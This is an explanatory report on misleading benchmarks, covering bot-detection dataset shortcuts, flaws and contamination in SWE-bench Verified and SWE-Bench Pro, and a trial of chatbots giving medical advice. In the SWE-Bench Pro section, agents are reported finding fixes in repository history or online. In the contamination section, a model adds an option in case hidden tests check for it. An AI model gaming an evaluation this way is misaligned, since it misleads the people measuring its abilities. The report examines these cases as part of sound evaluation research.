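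When the bots and people in a dataset were collected in different ways, a detector can score well by recognising how each account was collected. Testing it on accounts held back from training would not reveal this, because the shortcut is equally present in the training and test parts of a single dataset. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes this point about fake-news datasets.

### One question is often enough

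Hays and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in 11 datasets by training decision trees, which sort cases by yes/no questions, such as whether an account has more than 100 followers. The training algorithm finds the question that best separates bots from humans, then repeats the search within each of the two groups. Each account gets the label that most training accounts in its final group had. The researchers allowed at most four questions per account so that they could read the whole tree and see why it worked.

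They also reported balanced accuracy, because some datasets contain far more accounts of one kind than of the other:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of bots labelled as bots + share of humans labelled as humans)

The dataset yang-2013, for example, has 10,000 humans and 1,000 bots. A classifier that labelled every account human would be right 91 per cent of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

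On cresci-2017, one of the most widely used datasets, either of two questions was enough on its own to classify accounts with an accuracy of 0.98. The best published detector, a neural network that reads tweets, did only about 0.02 better. One of the questions was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake", and accounts that had were human. When the researchers looked some of them up, they found that an automated account had replied to the tweet to ask about the person's situation. The dataset's creators later confirmed that its human accounts came from their earlier work on detecting natural disasters through Twitter. The question therefore identifies people whom that study had contacted, and would be useless for finding bots elsewhere.

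On TwiBot-20, a rule that classified verified accounts as human and all others as bots had an accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.87 for the best detector. Feng and colleagues had labelled all verified accounts as human, so the rule repeats part of the labelling procedure and classifies every bot correctly. Its balanced accuracy of 0.80 therefore implies that it classifies about 60 per cent of the humans correctly, since (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8. The other 40 per cent are unverified, so it classifies them as bots. Very few people on Twitter were verified in 2020, so on the platform as a whole the rule would have classified almost everyone as a bot.

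On caverlee-2011, a dataset collected with honeypots, a classifier using two questions scored 0.91. An important clue was the account's creation date. Twitter tends to suspend spammers, so those who reached the honeypots mostly had new accounts.

Simple trees did not do well on every dataset. On rtbust-2019, their accuracy was 0.71, which is 0.22 below the best detector's. The dataset's creators had identified bots by the timing of their retweets, data that Hays and colleagues did not have. They suspect a simple tree would do much better with it, but could not test this.

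### Detectors often fail on other datasets

These results would also make sense if bots were so different from people that one question could tell them apart. To find out, Hays and colleagues trained detectors on some datasets and tested them on others. They used random forests, in which many decision trees vote, so that a failure would not simply reflect the crudeness of one small tree. The forests received only four facts about each account, which nearly all the datasets record: the number of followers it had, accounts it followed, tweets it had posted and Twitter lists that included it.

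The table gives balanced accuracies for ten of the datasets. The last column comes from random forests trained on all the datasets except the one in that row.

| Dataset | Longest run of questions in the simple tree | Simple tree trained on the same dataset | Random forest trained on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| midterm-2018 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
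| caverlee-2011 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| cresci-2015 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| stock-2018 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| gilani-2017 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| feedback-2019 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| yang-2013 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| rtbust-2019 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

The forest trained without TwiBot-20 had a balanced accuracy of 0.78 on new accounts from its training datasets, but only 0.55 on TwiBot-20. Forests trained on a single dataset usually did no better than chance on the others.

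Detectors transferred much better to cresci-2017, cresci-2015 and midterm-2018. Hays and colleagues attribute this to shared data or to similar collection methods within one research group. That fits the two Cresci datasets, which contain the same purchased followers, so the forests had already been trained on some of the bots in the test. It fits midterm-2018 less well, because the Botometer team, which made it, has only one other dataset in the table, feedback-2019, with just 519 accounts. The forests may also have learned some real differences between bots and people.

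### What the two results show together

If a simple rule works on a dataset, either the task is easy or the dataset contains a shortcut. If the task were easy, a detector trained on one fair sample should also work on another. Most of these detectors did not, so the rules probably rely on the way each dataset was made.

This inference assumes that the datasets sample the same task, which may be wrong. Purchased followers and political spammers behave differently, so a detector trained on one could fail on the other even if both datasets were flawless. Hays and colleagues therefore checked whether simple decision trees could predict which dataset a bot of a given type came from. For spam bots from seven datasets, the balanced accuracy was 0.75, compared with less than 0.15 for guessing. Bots of the same type therefore still differed by dataset. This weakens the objection but does not remove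 it, since two networks of spam bots may differ because different people run them.

Bots also change over time. Feng and colleagues found that Botometer's accuracy was 0.96 on cresci-2017 but 0.56 on TwiBot-20, and concluded that bots had evolved to evade detection. A fault in the datasets could cause the same drop. The simple trees can help distinguish the two explanations, because their questions about earthquakes and badges both identify the humans, and changes in bots would not explain why the humans in a benchmark had tweeted about earthquakes.

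Another weakness is that the transfer test used only four counts, and a detector with more information might transfer better. Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, gave a language model a written description of each profile and a summary of the account's posts. They trained it on 13 older datasets, using a method that discourages the model from learning which dataset an account came from. It classified 79.8 per cent of accounts in TwiBot-20 correctly, clearly better than most earlier methods.

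Yet checking for the verification badge alone classifies 82 per cent of TwiBot-20 accounts correctly. The 13 training datasets also included a collection of verified celebrities, so the new detector could have learned the same shortcut. A transfer test can only expose shortcuts that the datasets do not share, so success on a second dataset is weaker evidence than failure.

### The reply from the makers of the datasets

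Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, who made cresci-2017, replied in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023) that the simple trees used information that should have been off limits. They argued that someone looking for unknown bots would not know how a research team had found its human accounts, so a tree that exploits this knowledge has no bearing on real detectors.

However, a neural network that reads the tweets in cresci-2017 can also use the word "earthquake". Hays and colleagues did not propose their trees as detectors. Their result means that we can't tell from a high score on cresci-2017 whether a detector is good or relies on the shortcut. The reply is right that this doesn't show the best detectors rely on it.

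Cresci and colleagues also argue that the bots in a dataset look alike because one operator often runs a whole network of them, so the people who collected the data aren't at fault. This is a fair point about bots, but it doesn't explain the shortcuts that identify humans. They add that some newer methods need no labelled training data because they search for groups of accounts that act in coordination. Hays and colleagues did not test such methods. These methods can't learn a shortcut from labels, but scoring them on a benchmark still requires correct labels.

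The two sides agree on more than the tone of the reply suggests. Cresci and colleagues accept that the datasets are biased to some extent, and say that they and others had already reported that detectors trained on labelled accounts struggle with new bots. In a July 2025 revision, co-authored by two members of the Botometer team, they call it a misconception that bot detection is solved. They also argue that nobody can draw a random sample of bots, because nobody knows how many hidden networks exist. If so, a score on any existing dataset is poor evidence about bots in general.

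### Studies that used a detector as a first step

Social scientists often run a bot detector before studying something else, such as who spreads false news or joins online protests, so the detector's mistakes carry through to their results. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, followed the Botometer scores of 4,134 accounts over time. They found that the scores varied enough to produce errors even with a cautious threshold, and concluded that most studies using the tool would count many humans as bots and vice versa.

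The problem is worse when bots are rare. Suppose 5 per cent of 10,000 accounts are bots and a detector correctly labels 90 per cent of each group. It will flag 450 bots and 950 humans, so about two thirds of the "bots" in the study will be people. The transfer test produced larger errors. On yang-2013, the forest trained on the other datasets had an accuracy of 0.32 and a balanced accuracy of 0.62. With ten humans for every bot, those figures imply that it found nearly all the bots but also labelled about three quarters of the humans as bots.

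Errors that follow a pattern can do more damage than random ones. If a study of how bots and people spread news used the verified badge to tell them apart, it would be comparing ordinary users with public figures. No serious study would rely on the badge alone, but a complex detector trained on TwiBot-20 could learn that rule among others, and social scientists who used the detector might not notice.

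Cresci and colleagues reject the conclusion that bot research is therefore useless. Platforms have removed accounts that researchers identified as bots, and some later removals matched academic findings. These cases are good evidence that detectors find real bots, but they don't show how many people the detectors flag by mistake. Cresci and colleagues recommend checking a sample of a detector's results by hand in every new study. This would help estimate the number of mistakes, although the checkers would again have to judge accounts by eye.

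### Bots that use language models

Language models have made bots' posts harder to tell from people's. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found one network of bots by searching for "as an ai language model", a phrase that ChatGPT used when it refused a request and that some bots had posted by accident. Of 100 accounts they checked, 76 probably belonged to people quoting ChatGPT. Several of the others kept linking to the same three websites, and a search for those links turned up 1,140 accounts. The detection tool Botometer recognised almost none of them as bots.

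For comparison, Yang and Menczer took 1,140 human accounts from four older datasets, with tweets from years before ChatGPT. They scored each account by averaging its tweets' scores on OpenAI's detector of machine-written text. The best threshold gave an F1 score of 0.84. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and is high only if a detector finds most of the bots and most of the accounts it flags are bots.

Yang and Menczer also tried the same threshold on 1,986 accounts from a random sample of tweets, a test few makers of detectors run. It flagged 815 of them. They examined the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the text detector gave high scores even to "amen". Nobody knows how many of the 815 were bots, but the benchmark result gave little warning of so many false alarms.

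Other researchers now use the 2,280 accounts as a benchmark called fox8-23. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *TRACE-Bot* that their detector was 98.5 per cent accurate on fox8-23 and 97.5 per cent accurate on BotSim-24, a dataset from a simulated social network. The detector uses an account's profile, its pattern of activity and signs of machine-written text in its posts. When it used only the profile, it was 98.5 per cent accurate on fox8-23 and 99 per cent accurate on BotSim-24.

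Wang and colleagues conclude that profiles contain strong signals. But the bots and humans in fox8-23 came from different sources and different years, so the detector may again be recognising where the accounts came from. Either way, the scores are not evidence that the detector can recognise machine-written posts, since it did as well without them.

The detector from Qiao and colleagues reached 96.4 per cent on fox8-23 without training on it. However, its training data included three of the four datasets that supplied fox8-23's human accounts. Some of the same people may therefore appear in both, which makes the score weaker evidence that the detector transfers to new data.

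In *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, Katyal (2026) proposes detecting bots from an account's history and profile, which a bot's operator can't change just by having a language model rewrite its posts. On 2,432 Twitter accounts, a detector of this kind gave a random bot a higher score than a random human 97.7 per cent of the time. In that dataset, 46 per cent of the humans had a verified badge, compared with 1 per cent of the bots. The badge is one of 24 features, so it may not explain the whole result. But Twitter has since started selling badges, and a bot's operator can buy one. Katyal also ran the detector on 100 accounts from TwiBot-20, but without their labels, so that test can't show how often the detector was right.

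*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends a harder comparison group of people who post as often as bots but show no signs of coordination, so that a detector can't succeed by picking out the busiest accounts. For fox8-23, the data on these people would also have to come from 2023, or a detector could still use the age of the data to tell them from bots.

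## Repairing open-source code as a test of software engineering

Software is an attractive subject for a benchmark because anyone can check a program by running it. In the best-known example, SWE-bench, AI systems have to fix reported problems in real open-source programs. A scoring program then tests the repaired code, so no person has to judge it. SWE-bench and its successors, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, have been among the main measures of how well AI can program.

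### How a resolved issue becomes a test item

Open-source projects publish their code in a repository, often on the website GitHub. Users report a bug or request a feature by opening an issue. A developer who has a solution submits a pull request, which contains a patch (the proposed changes to the code). The project's maintainers review the patch and decide whether to merge it into the program. Many pull requests also add tests, short pieces of code that check whether the program behaves as it should.

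For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without the developer's fix, and discarded any pull request in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 pull requests, about 2.5 per cent of the original number.

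Each of these became a test item. The AI system receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the code has 438,000 lines, and the developer's fix added or removed only 33 lines.

The scoring program applies the system's patch and runs two sets of tests that the system has not seen. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The pass-to-pass tests worked before and should still work, which is a check that the patch has not broken something else. The score on n items is

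score = (1/n) Σ rᵢ

where rᵢ is 1 if the patch for item i passes every test of both kinds, and 0 if it fails even one. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, scored 1.96 per cent.

SWE-bench's items are much closer to the real task than MNIST's digits are to sorting mail, because real users wrote the issues and real developers resolved them. But the developers wrote their tests to check their own solutions, not other people's. The system also can't ask the user what an issue means, and no maintainer reads the patch.

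### From 1,699 reviewed items to SWE-bench Verified

The tests soon caused problems. One item required the program to display a warning in the exact words that developers had chosen in a pull request discussion that the AI system could not see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company tried to remove such items with help from SWE-bench's makers.

OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 items drawn at random from the 2,294. Three developers rated each item on whether the issue was clear enough and whether the tests might reject valid solutions. The most severe of the three ratings counted, so a single reviewer could eliminate an item. The reviewers flagged 38.3 per cent of items for unclear issues and 61.1 per cent for unfair tests. In all, OpenAI discarded 68.3 per cent, which left about 540. To create SWE-bench Verified, it kept as many of the longest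 jobs as it could and filled the remaining places at random to reach 500.

GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, scored 16 per cent on the original benchmark and 33.2 per cent on the new one. Models also did better among items that developers expected to take equally long, so the removal of long jobs can't fully explain the improvement. Because OpenAI removed the vague requests, the new benchmark can't measure how well a model works out what a user wants, which is part of a developer's job.

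The surviving items are mostly small repairs. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that reviewers expected an experienced engineer to need less than 15 minutes for 39 per cent of them, between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52 per cent, and more than four hours for only three items. About 87 per cent of all the items are bug fixes, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

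The 500 items also come from very few repositories. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 46 per cent of them, according to *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026). A system that improved by ten points on Django alone would therefore gain 4.6 points overall. The five largest repositories supply more than 80 per cent of the items.

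A system that does well on these items may not be good at other work, even on Django itself. Shibaev and colleagues tested seven fairly small models that other developers had trained to resolve issues of the SWE-bench kind. The training had raised their scores on Verified by 13 to 33 points. The models were given four other tests: writing a missing function in Django's code, completing a half-written one, repairing a broken one, and solving self-contained programming puzzles. Scores were lower after the training in 18 of the 28 comparisons and higher in 10. Skywork-SWE's score rose from 7 to 38 per cent on Verified but fell from 47 to 42 per cent on repairing broken functions.

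Two of the seven models sometimes failed to follow instructions, which explains some of the largest drops. Each model also had only one attempt per item. The result can't be extended to the leading models, whose developers train them on far more than one kind of task. Shibaev and colleagues accept that models from a stronger class tend to be better at most kinds of coding. Their evidence counts against using Verified to choose between models with similar scores, especially if one of them was trained for the test.

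### Tests that reject correct patches

By early 2026 the best score on Verified had reached 80.9 per cent, and progress had slowed. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's audit of 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each item.

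The auditors found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 items (59.4 per cent), or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. In 35.5 per cent of the audited items, the tests required implementation details that were not in the issue. In another 18.8 per cent, they checked for features beyond those described in the issue. A further 5.1 per cent had other faults.

An item from the Python code checker pylint illustrates the first kind of flaw. A user complained that pylint's diagram-drawing program ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests load a function of that name, but the name appears nowhere in the user's issue. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name therefore fails before the tests have checked anything.

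The second kind of flaw often comes from pull requests that did several things at once. A developer working on sympy, a mathematics program, resolved three issues with one pull request. The benchmark item describes only one of the three, but its tests cover them all. OpenAI saw models fix the described issue correctly but fail the tests for the other two.

Brand and Denain had put the share of invalid items at only 5 to 10 per cent in June 2025. They checked 40 of the 85 items that none of five leading systems could solve, judged 14 invalid, and extrapolated. OpenAI examined more items, with more people, so its figure is probably more accurate. It may be too low, since nobody audited the other 362 items. Because o3 solved those consistently, few of them can have tests that are impossible to pass, but some might have tests that are too easy.

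An experiment by Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, lends some support to OpenAI's diagnosis. They gave Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, a precise specification of what the repaired code should do, written with access to the hidden tests. Its score on Verified rose from 85 to about 95 per cent. When the model was told only where to make the change, it scored 88 per cent, so most of the gain came from learning exactly how the code should behave. The model could evidently write the code for about two thirds of the items it had failed, once the requirements were spelled out. The issue may have left out some of these requirements, but a good developer would probably have worked out others. The researchers also screened the specifications for details that would give away the fix, such as names taken from the patch, so the experiment provides little evidence about items like pylint's,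 where the missing detail is a name.

### Patches that pass the tests but would not be merged

The tests can also be too lenient, passing patches that are wrong in cases they don't cover or too badly written for any maintainer to want. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, published a study of how often this happens.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 items, and decided whether they would merge each one or request changes. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68 per cent of these. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another, or with their predecessors,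 so METR divided every model's merge rate by this figure:

adjusted rate = share of the model's patches accepted / 0.68

A model whose patches the maintainers would merge 34 per cent of the time thus gets an adjusted rate of 50 per cent.

Even after this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the scores from the hidden tests (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points without it. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged as they stood. Maintainers rejected many for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, but they judged that others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem. METR found a similar gap when it counted every patch that maintainers considered at least 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable, so the gap was not just due to fussiness about details.

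METR also estimated the length of task each model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a person would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when its work was graded by the tests, but only about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. These estimates are rough because so few items in Verified take a person more than an hour.

The models in METR's study had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a pull request after a reviewer comments on it. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks that better instructions could have solved many of the problems. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the issues were old and the maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

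The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, and one maintainer did all the pytest reviews. None of the reviewers came from Django. The 68 per cent baseline is based on 47 patches, so chance could have moved it by more than ten points in either direction. METR's margin of error does not include this uncertainty.

The problem persists with newer models. Ma and colleagues took the Claude Opus 4.8 patches that had passed the hidden tests and had AI auditors try to write a further test that the developer's patch would pass and the model's would fail. These tests lowered the score from 85.0 to 58.2 per cent, which means that almost a third of the passing patches behaved differently from the developer's in at least one case. That share probably overstates how many patches were faulty, because two developers can reasonably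 handle an unusual input in different ways, and a test that accepts only the original developer's way has the same flaw as the pylint item.

### How OpenAI's figures fit with METR's

METR also checked whether the hidden tests rejected acceptable patches, by showing maintainers 31 patches that had failed them. The patches covered 27 issues, and for only one of these (3.7 per cent) had the tests rejected a patch that a maintainer would merge. This figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 59.4 per cent, because the two measure different things on different items.

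OpenAI deliberately chose items that a strong model kept failing, and unfair items are overrepresented in such a group. Suppose 82 of the 500 items are unfair, meaning that no model can pass them without inside knowledge. A weak model that solves 200 items fails 300, so unfair items make up 27 per cent of its failures. A strong model that solves 400 fails only 100, and the unfair share rises to 82 per cent. METR's models included some fairly weak ones, which often failed because their patches were wrong.

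OpenAI's engineers checked whether an item's tests could reject a correct patch, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular patch was good enough to merge. A bad patch can also fail an unfair test. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches, so they would have rejected some correct AI patches regardless of the test results.

Finally, 27 issues is a small sample, and METR did not pick them at random. Even in a random sample, one error in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19 per cent. METR's main result assumes that the tests never wrongly reject a patch. That result held when METR corrected for the observed rate of 3.7 per cent, but a much higher rate would narrow the gap.

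Because the two kinds of error push the score in opposite directions, they can partly cancel out. Let q be the share of a system's patches that are good, b the share of good patches that the tests reject, and a the share of bad patches that they accept. The score is then

S = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a

Suppose the tests reject 10 per cent of good patches. If they also accept 10 per cent of bad ones, a score of 74 per cent means that 80 per cent of the patches are good. If they accept half of the bad ones, the same score means that only 60 per cent are good. Nobody can tell from the score alone which case applies, and the two error rates probably differ from one model to another.

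### Models that remember the fix

The projects in SWE-bench are public, so their fixes are likely to be in models' training data, a problem that researchers call contamination.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one Django item, the tests require a new option called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the option from the release notes for a later version of Django and added it in case hidden tests checked for it.

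To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies about every item in Verified, adapting its prompts over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact wording from the issue, for some of the items. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a developer's code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced the text of an issue and its fix when given little more than the item's identification number.

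Contamination makes unfair tests harder to interpret. A model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` can pass the pylint item, while a model that programs better but was not trained on the fix will probably fail it. OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark", and stopped reporting scores on it. The evidence of exposure is strong, but OpenAI published examples rather than a count, and a model that can reproduce a fix when prompted might have been able to write it anyway. The number of points that memorization adds to a typical score is therefore still unknown.

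### What happened to SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers report scores on SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, had built it as a harder test on the same principle. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. In the Python tasks, according to Ma and colleagues, the change averages 146 lines, compared with 14 in Verified.

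The best score on Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI audited this benchmark as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). Five engineers per task reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates OpenAI's post to 8 July 2026, less than five months after the recommendation.

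Some tests could again reject a correct solution. In one task, the instructions asked for a single space where the hidden test expected two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all the tasks, more than twice the agents' figure.

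The best model's score of 80.3 per cent means it passed 587 tasks. If 249 are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. It might have done so because the tests were lax, because it guessed an unstated requirement, or because it had seen the answer. But the broken tasks can't explain all of the progress. Even if every one of them went from failed to passed, they would account for only 34 of the 57 points gained, so at least 23 points must have come from tasks in which the reviewers confirmed no serious fault.

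Some of those 23 points may still not reflect programming skill. A repository normally contains the full history of its code, so an agent can sometimes look up the later fix. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes agents doing this and also searching for the repaired code online. CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that stronger models might find other ways to get the fix. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 for the same reason.

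CAIS also found that a model's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the software that lets it run commands and edit files. The small model GPT-5.4 nano scored 37 per cent with a plain command line and 52 per cent with OpenAI's Codex. A score on Pro therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and a company that uses the model with different software may get a different result.

OpenAI stood to gain from Pro's removal. Its Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on Pro in Artificial Analysis's tests, against 64 to 84 on other benchmarks, and it moved up the ranking when Artificial Analysis replaced Pro. But anyone can check whether a test requires two spaces, and Artificial Analysis had decided to replace Pro weeks before OpenAI's post.

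### What coding agents can do in late 2026

Current agents can fix most clearly described bugs in established open-source code without help. Brand and Denain wrote in 2025 that very high scores on SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence of this ability. Models have since come close to that level, although some of their success is due to memorization and lax tests. Several newer benchmarks have harder tasks or stricter standards.

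Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades patches on whether they are fit to merge. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had open-source maintainers write the criteria for the first version. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, according to the company's *Introducing FrontierCode*. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code licensed from private companies, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. SWE-CoWork places agents in a simulated software company with 26 artificial colleagues, who each know some of the requirements. Faisal (2026) reports its results in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*.

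| Benchmark | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Every hidden test passes | 85.0% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Weighted score on criteria for merging, zero if an essential one fails | 45.5% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Real-SWE | The agent resolves a task in private company code | 38.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| SWE-CoWork | The agent completes a whole assignment | under 8% (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra) |

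The results are lower partly because the scoring is stricter and partly because the tasks are harder. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, and FrontierCode's 45.5 per cent is an average of partial marks, not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. SWE-CoWork's figure understates how much the same two models got right, since they passed about 63 per cent of its fail-to-pass tests. If an assignment had six independent requirements and an agent met each one 63 per cent of the time, it would meet all six, as an employer usually needs, only 6 per cent of the time.

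Records of real pull requests are more encouraging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates that maintainers merge 84.3 per cent of pull requests from Claude and 73.5 per cent of those from Codex, but only 43 per cent of those from Devin. The first two figures are well above the merge rates in METR's study. However, people choose which jobs to give an agent, and they can send a patch back or correct it themselves. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an earlier finding that nearly half of Claude Code's merged pull requests had needed human revision. These merge rates therefore reflect human help that agents don't get on SWE-bench.

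A merged patch may still need fixing later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and compared them with human ones in the same repositories. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests. If 10 per cent of human pull requests needed a fix, for example, about 15 per cent of the agents' would. The agent that wrote the original code also made 69.6 per cent of the fixes. Agents may have received different jobs from people, so the comparison can't establish that they are more careless. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that, on several measures of code quality and later upkeep, agents differ more from one another than from people.

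SWE-bench can't measure whether an agent's code makes later work harder, because every item starts from code that human developers wrote. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested how well agents build on their own work. They arranged real changes from 50 repositories into sequences of three tasks. Agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. When Pan and colleagues also required all the earlier tests to pass, the gap grew to 14 points.

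Most of the damage came from the agents' earlier mistakes. Two thirds of their own starting versions failed at least one earlier test, and the agents rarely fixed the fault. The disadvantage disappeared when the starting version passed every earlier test and the next task was still unsolved.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) reached a less reassuring result with older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They removed working functions from a program, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only versions that passed the existing tests. An agent then had to resolve an issue in either the rewritten code or the human original. Agents did worse on the rewritten code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 13.1 points. The clearest warning signs were small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled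 errors, which the existing tests had not caught. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it is unclear whether newer agents write code that is easier to build on.

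## Medical questions and what happens when patients ask them

Medical benchmarks often leave out the patient, much as SWE-bench leaves out the maintainer who would have to accept a patch. MedQA, the most widely used medical benchmark, takes its multiple-choice questions from licensing exams for doctors. Each question describes a case in medical terms and includes the details a candidate needs to answer it. But someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has to work out which details matter, describe them, and decide what to do about the reply.

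*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32 per cent of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41 per cent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

### A trial with members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether chatbots help with that decision. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). They revised each scenario until they agreed on which of five options, from self-care to an ambulance, was the right course of action. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

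The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups, three of which used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants read one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they thought relevant. Each group supplied 600 responses. A response counted as naming a relevant condition if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

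The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent.

The control group, who used their usual methods, chose an action about as well as the chatbot users and were significantly better at naming a condition. Their odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95 per cent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users' responses were right (odds of 0.5), about 47 per cent of the control group's were right (odds of 0.88).

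The comparison with the control group is more reliable than the comparison with the models alone. Wrong conditions were not penalized, so a longer list was more likely to contain a right one. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and if the models listed more when they answered alone, that would explain part of their lead. The participants were also role-playing. Real patients can check how they feel when a chatbot asks a follow-up question, but they may also be frightened or in pain, so it is hard to say whether they would do better or worse.

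The trial ran from August to October 2024, so the models it tested are more than two years old and much weaker than current ones. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether people using them would do better too.

### Where the conversations went wrong

In the conversations, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition 66 per cent of the time, Llama 3 67 per cent and Command R+ 73 per cent. All three had done much better when given the full scenario, so some of the information never reached them. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the reply could be.

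The models also made mistakes. When two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, one received the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

Users then had to choose among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 per cent were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, so users did little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions. Chance could account for some of the difference between models.

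Lack of medical knowledge is probably not the whole reason. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

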